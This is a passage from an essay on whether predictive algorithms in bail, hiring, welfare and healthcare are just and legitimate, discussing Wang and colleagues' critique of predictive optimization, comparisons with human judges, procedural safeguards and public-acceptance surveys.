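The lottery reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A man with a 22 percent chance would be in the lottery, but a woman with the same record would have a chance of just under 20 percent and would be left out. She would lose a chance of a place rather than a certain place. The lottery also adds no places, so everyone it helps takes a place from someone else.

Measuring severity takes more judgement than Jain and colleagues suggest. Imagine that one tool shuts the same 5 percent of people out of every warehouse job in a region, and another shuts the same 20 percent out of every orchestra. The second tool affects more people, but the first probably closes off more jobs. A regulator can't say which is more severe without judging how much each opportunity matters. Jain and colleagues write of "choice-worthy life paths" but leave aside which roles a society should value. Software designers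 can reasonably leave that question aside too, but a regulator has to answer it to rank bottlenecks.

Some of the disagreements about injustice then return. For example, a mother may be unable to get back into paid work after several years at home. A relational egalitarian will think she has lost a great deal, because she now depends on her partner's income. Someone who considers raising children as good a life as any other may think she has lost less.

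People agree more about extreme cases. Almost everyone needs an income, somewhere to live, medical care and freedom from jail, whatever else they want from life. Rawls called such all-purpose goods primary goods. A regulator can therefore treat pretrial detention as more serious than rejection by an orchestra without taking sides on much else.

Regulators also have to decide whether to look for patterns among individuals or among groups. They don't need to sort people by race or sex to find individuals whom every employer rejects. But Jain and colleagues also count patterned inequality as a form of severity, and measuring it requires choosing which groups matter. They quote Eidelson's concern that prediction cuts against "the urgent project of scrambling existing patterns" in inequality, a project that people who doubt those patterns are unjust do not share.

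It is also unclear what a severe but justified bottleneck requires anyone to do. Abolishing medical licenses, for example, would endanger patients. A government could fund more places at medical schools instead, but the severity of the bottleneck isn't a reason to choose that remedy over others. A Nozickian would say that even a person whom every employer rejects has no claim against any of them.

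The severity argument works best against a shared hiring tool that wrongly rejects the same qualified people everywhere. People who value merit or wide opportunity can object to such a tool, and employers can vary their tools without knowing why those people scored badly. The argument also supports Green's proposals to detain fewer people and reduce the later effects of detention, since jail is severe for anyone. But it can't settle whether jailing 51 percent of one group and 39 percent of another is a further wrong, because that depends on what one thinks of the base rates.

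### Whether systems keep their promises

Another approach is to ask whether a system works as its developers claim. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, apply this test to systems that make decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions about their futures. A college uses such a system if it admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades, but not if its software imitates admissions officers' past decisions. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences. These include COMPAS, the hospital score that used costs to measure medical need, and tools for hiring, lending and child protection.

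Wang and colleagues start from developers' common claims that their systems are accurate, fair and efficient. The public has put up with such systems because of these claims, so in Wang and colleagues' view, a system that doesn't live up to them fails a minimum condition for legitimacy. They raise seven objections, which they think better engineering can't easily resolve. They don't adopt a theory of legitimacy, and they leave out objections to whole institutions, such as the criminal justice system.

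| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra support will do little |
| The data measure something other than the goal | Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests |
| The people in the data differ from the people the tool scores | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so its thresholds lead to too much detention |
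| People's futures are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about each defendant does nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance between groups | A calibrated score can't have equal false positive rates when base rates differ |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Staff have to explain decisions, correct data and hear complaints |
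| People adapt to the test | COMPAS asks defendants whether some people need rough treatment to send them a message, and they can guess which answer is safer |

Most of these objections weaken the promise of accuracy, while unequal performance concerns fairness and the cost of appeals concerns efficiency. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight cases. In 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and case, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to company secrecy and a lack of published research. They chose the eight systems for their importance and available documentation, so the review shows that the same problems recur in prominent systems, but not how common they are among all systems of this kind.

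Wang and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof should fall on developers and the organizations that use their tools. On their project page, they call any such system illegitimate unless the developer explains how it avoids the seven flaws, and they list questions for developers to answer. Otherwise, critics have to prove the same failures again for each new product. Wang and colleagues would require more justification from governments than from companies, and more when people have no alternative, the consequences are severe, or the decision imposes a burden such as jail. They would require little from a travel agency that predicts who might want a vacation.

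This rule would have helped Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada. His constitutional claims failed because he had no study showing that the prison service's risk tools were biased against Indigenous prisoners. Under the rule, the prison service would have had to show that the tools worked for them.

Wang and colleagues have changed how they state their thesis. In 2022, they wrote that the problems with predictive optimization "render it presumptively illegitimate". In the 2024 version, they wrote that the problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". The later wording is easier to defend, because evidence can show whether a tool predicts as well as its seller claimed. Concluding that the tool is illegitimate also requires assuming that its failure to perform as claimed removes the justification for using it. A court could reply that a disappointing tool may still be better than a judge's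 intuition.

### Comparing predictions with human judgement

Some evidence supports that reply. Narayanan cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail decisions, in which an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. In a later study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, only 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. Those judges seemed to use information that the algorithm lacked.

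If the simulation is even half right, a court that rejects the algorithm because its developers haven't met their burden of proof could leave many people in jail needlessly. A burden that applies only to new tools protects existing practice, however bad it is. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm.

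In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose treating a predictive tool as a change of policy and asking whether it leaves people better off than whatever the organization would do without it. The results they review are mixed. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, though the trial tested the whole program and so doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect. A widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67 percent of patients who had the condition, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Deaths fell at a hospital that introduced a different sepsis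 system, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

The effects of a tool also depend on who uses it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but Megan Stevenson found that both groups saw similar increases in release within the same county. Judges in mostly white rural counties had become more lenient than judges elsewhere. For example, suppose releases rise by 20 percentage points in rural counties and 5 in cities. If 80 percent of white defendants and 20 percent of Black defendants are in rural counties, the average increase is 17 points for white defendants and 8 for Black defendants. A test of the score alone would not reveal this gap.

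Better predictions also do not settle how much risk justifies detention. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, the algorithm in the simulation may still detain too many people, even though it selects them more accurately. One can question whether people know how bad jail or a robbery would be for them, or whether a defendant's freedom and a stranger's safety should count equally. But these questions would arise even if all defendants belonged to the same group.

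Narayanan mainly objects to hiring software because companies advertise bias audits while avoiding independent tests of whether their products predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video-analysis tool found that the same applicant scored much higher after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool that scored applicants at random could pass many bias audits, because it would, on average, select the same share of each group and have equal error rates, but its vendor could not prove a claim that it was accurate.

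An open lottery is just as random, but an employer who holds one makes no false claim about the applicants. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard when places are scarce and success is hard to predict. They think lotteries may be unsuitable for decisions such as bail, which call for stricter equality of treatment.

Several cases that looked like disputes about injustice can be clearly decided by checking whether the system delivered what was promised. The Austrian service promised greater efficiency, but WIFO's evaluation found that shifting resources away from people with low predicted prospects didn't achieve it. That is a reason to abandon the tiers, whatever one thinks of women's lower scores. Amsterdam's fraud model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, and the city dropped it.

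But the answer depends on what the developer promised. A vendor that claims only to sort résumés quickly can keep that promise with a bad product. A promise of fairness is especially hard to interpret, because the developer may have meant only calibration. Wang and colleagues argue that a system will be unjust if it considers people's present differences without the history behind them. This is a substantive view of fairness, and people who favor formal fairness will reject it.

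Green's perfect risk score would be accurate, pass the statistical tests and save judges time, as promised. Critics who object to it because of the base rates reopen the dispute over hierarchy, but they could object on other grounds. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, and some legal scholars think this fails to respect defendants as responsible agents. That objection concerns what the state owes every defendant, so it doesn't depend on how groups compare.

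### Authorization, reasons and appeals

People who disagree about justice sometimes accept a decision because of how officials reached it. They may want someone with public authority to choose the policy, and they may want reasons that the people affected could accept and a way to contest the result.

COMPAS did poorly on the first point. A company designed the score, and courts that bought it let the company make choices about bail that legislators might have wanted to make. Narayanan sees a similar problem in organ transplants, where algorithms have given more weight to total benefit and less to other moral considerations, apparently without much public debate.

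Authorizing an algorithm's goals is hard. In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials usually can't state their values in the abstract, and discover them by choosing between specific policies. Legislators would struggle to say how many days in jail are justified to prevent one burglary. They might do better comparing two versions of a bail tool, if they were shown how many people each would detain and how many of those released would probably commit new crimes.

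Public justification is the demand for reasons that everyone affected could accept. Secret calculations don't meet it, because a defendant can't assess reasons he can't see. False reasons, such as a claim that training doesn't help people who would in fact benefit from it, don't meet it either.

True reasons are harder to judge. Suppose a judge tells a defendant that people with his record are often arrested again. Green might say the defendant can reasonably reject this as a reason to jail him, because unjust conditions produced the pattern. A supporter of the score might say that potential victims can reasonably reject a policy of ignoring an accurate warning. Deciding whose rejection is reasonable requires a view about the base rates, so public justification does not avoid the original disagreement.

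A right to contest decisions works best against mistakes in someone's own file. The European Union's data protection law lets people obtain human intervention in some fully automated decisions and contest them, and Colorado's new law gives people a qualified right to human reconsideration. Narayanan thinks such protections have been harder to win than corrections to statistical disparities, because they require staff. He has also seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

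An appeal is less useful against a rule. A woman who received a lower score from the Austrian model because she was female could not have shown that her data were wrong. She would have had to argue that the service should not use sex in this way, and the adviser hearing her complaint would probably have had no power to change the model.

Procedural faults are therefore enough to reject a secret score that nobody with public authority chose and nobody can challenge. Procedure is much less decisive when officials have done everything properly. Canada's Parliament openly passed the law that denied Cheyenne Sharma the chance to serve her sentence at home, and she could challenge it all the way to the Supreme Court, but the judges still split five to four over whether it discriminated against Indigenous people.

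Narayanan would still leave such disputes to democratic politics, in which he includes public debate as well as elections. In 2016, an investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to have an address in the areas it covered. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks this perpetuated racial inequality, but he doubts that scholars can determine how much of it the company should correct. A fairness criterion that the public rejects will meet fierce resistance, however good the philosophical argument for it.

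He also notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, so the public may well choose to leave such gaps alone. People who lose the vote then have a reason to respect the result while they campaign to change it, but no reason to conclude that they were wrong about the injustice.

### Why acceptance does not show justification

If legitimacy depended only on what people accept, a survey could measure it. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin asked Americans to rate short descriptions of government decisions on potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole. Each description gave an error rate between 10 and 50 percent. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and 305 others rated decisions by humans.

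| Who made the decision | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional hired to oversee it | 8.9 |
| Program, with notice to citizens | −3.9 |
| Humans | −8.7 |
| Program, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.4 |

Each increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate lowered participants' ratings by about 15 points for humans and 11 for programs. Replacing notice alone with human oversight raised a program's rating by 11 points, about as much as cutting its error rate from 20 to 10 percent.

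But in these descriptions, the program's stated error rate was the same with or without a professional overseeing it. Participants may have assumed that someone would correct the mistakes later. Even so, an agency could apparently gain as much acceptance by hiring an overseer who changes nothing as by halving the number of patients it wrongly denies care, although the overseer would leave those patients with just as much reason to complain.

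*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine similar surveys about companies, each with 384 to 538 people. The decisions concerned online advertisements, music playlists, removing videos, hiring and insurance claims. A right to appeal raised the average rating of decisions with bad outcomes from −4 to 18, but made little difference when the outcome was good. Audits, impact assessments and human oversight had little effect, and in one survey decisions with these safeguards were rated slightly lower than decisions with simple notice. Oversight had helped in the government study, so its effect seems to depend on the setting or the wording.

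When participants read that a decision was partly based on race, the average rating fell to −34, and an appeal made no significant difference. Ratings were low even when the outcome was good. This suggests that many people object to any direct use of race. But participants weren't told which group benefited or why, so the results don't separate people who object to racial hierarchy from people who want decisions to ignore race altogether. The results also provide little evidence of how participants would react to a score like COMPAS, which doesn't use race as an input but has unequal error rates.

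Waldman and Martin recruited participants through an online marketplace and didn't aim for a nationally representative sample. They say their results don't show that using algorithms accords with equality or dignity, or that any form of oversight makes it legitimate in a democracy. A more representative sample wouldn't change that, because most participants were judging decisions about other people and knew only what they had read in a few sentences. A majority might accept a parole algorithm that would never be applied to them, or reject a fair one because they disliked its results.

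Public acceptance still matters because courts and agencies depend on people's willingness to comply. Widespread distrust is a good reason to look more closely at a policy, and it may be a sign that officials haven't explained themselves. But a prisoner who asks why an algorithm should influence his release needs an answer about the algorithm and his case, which a high approval rating doesn't provide.
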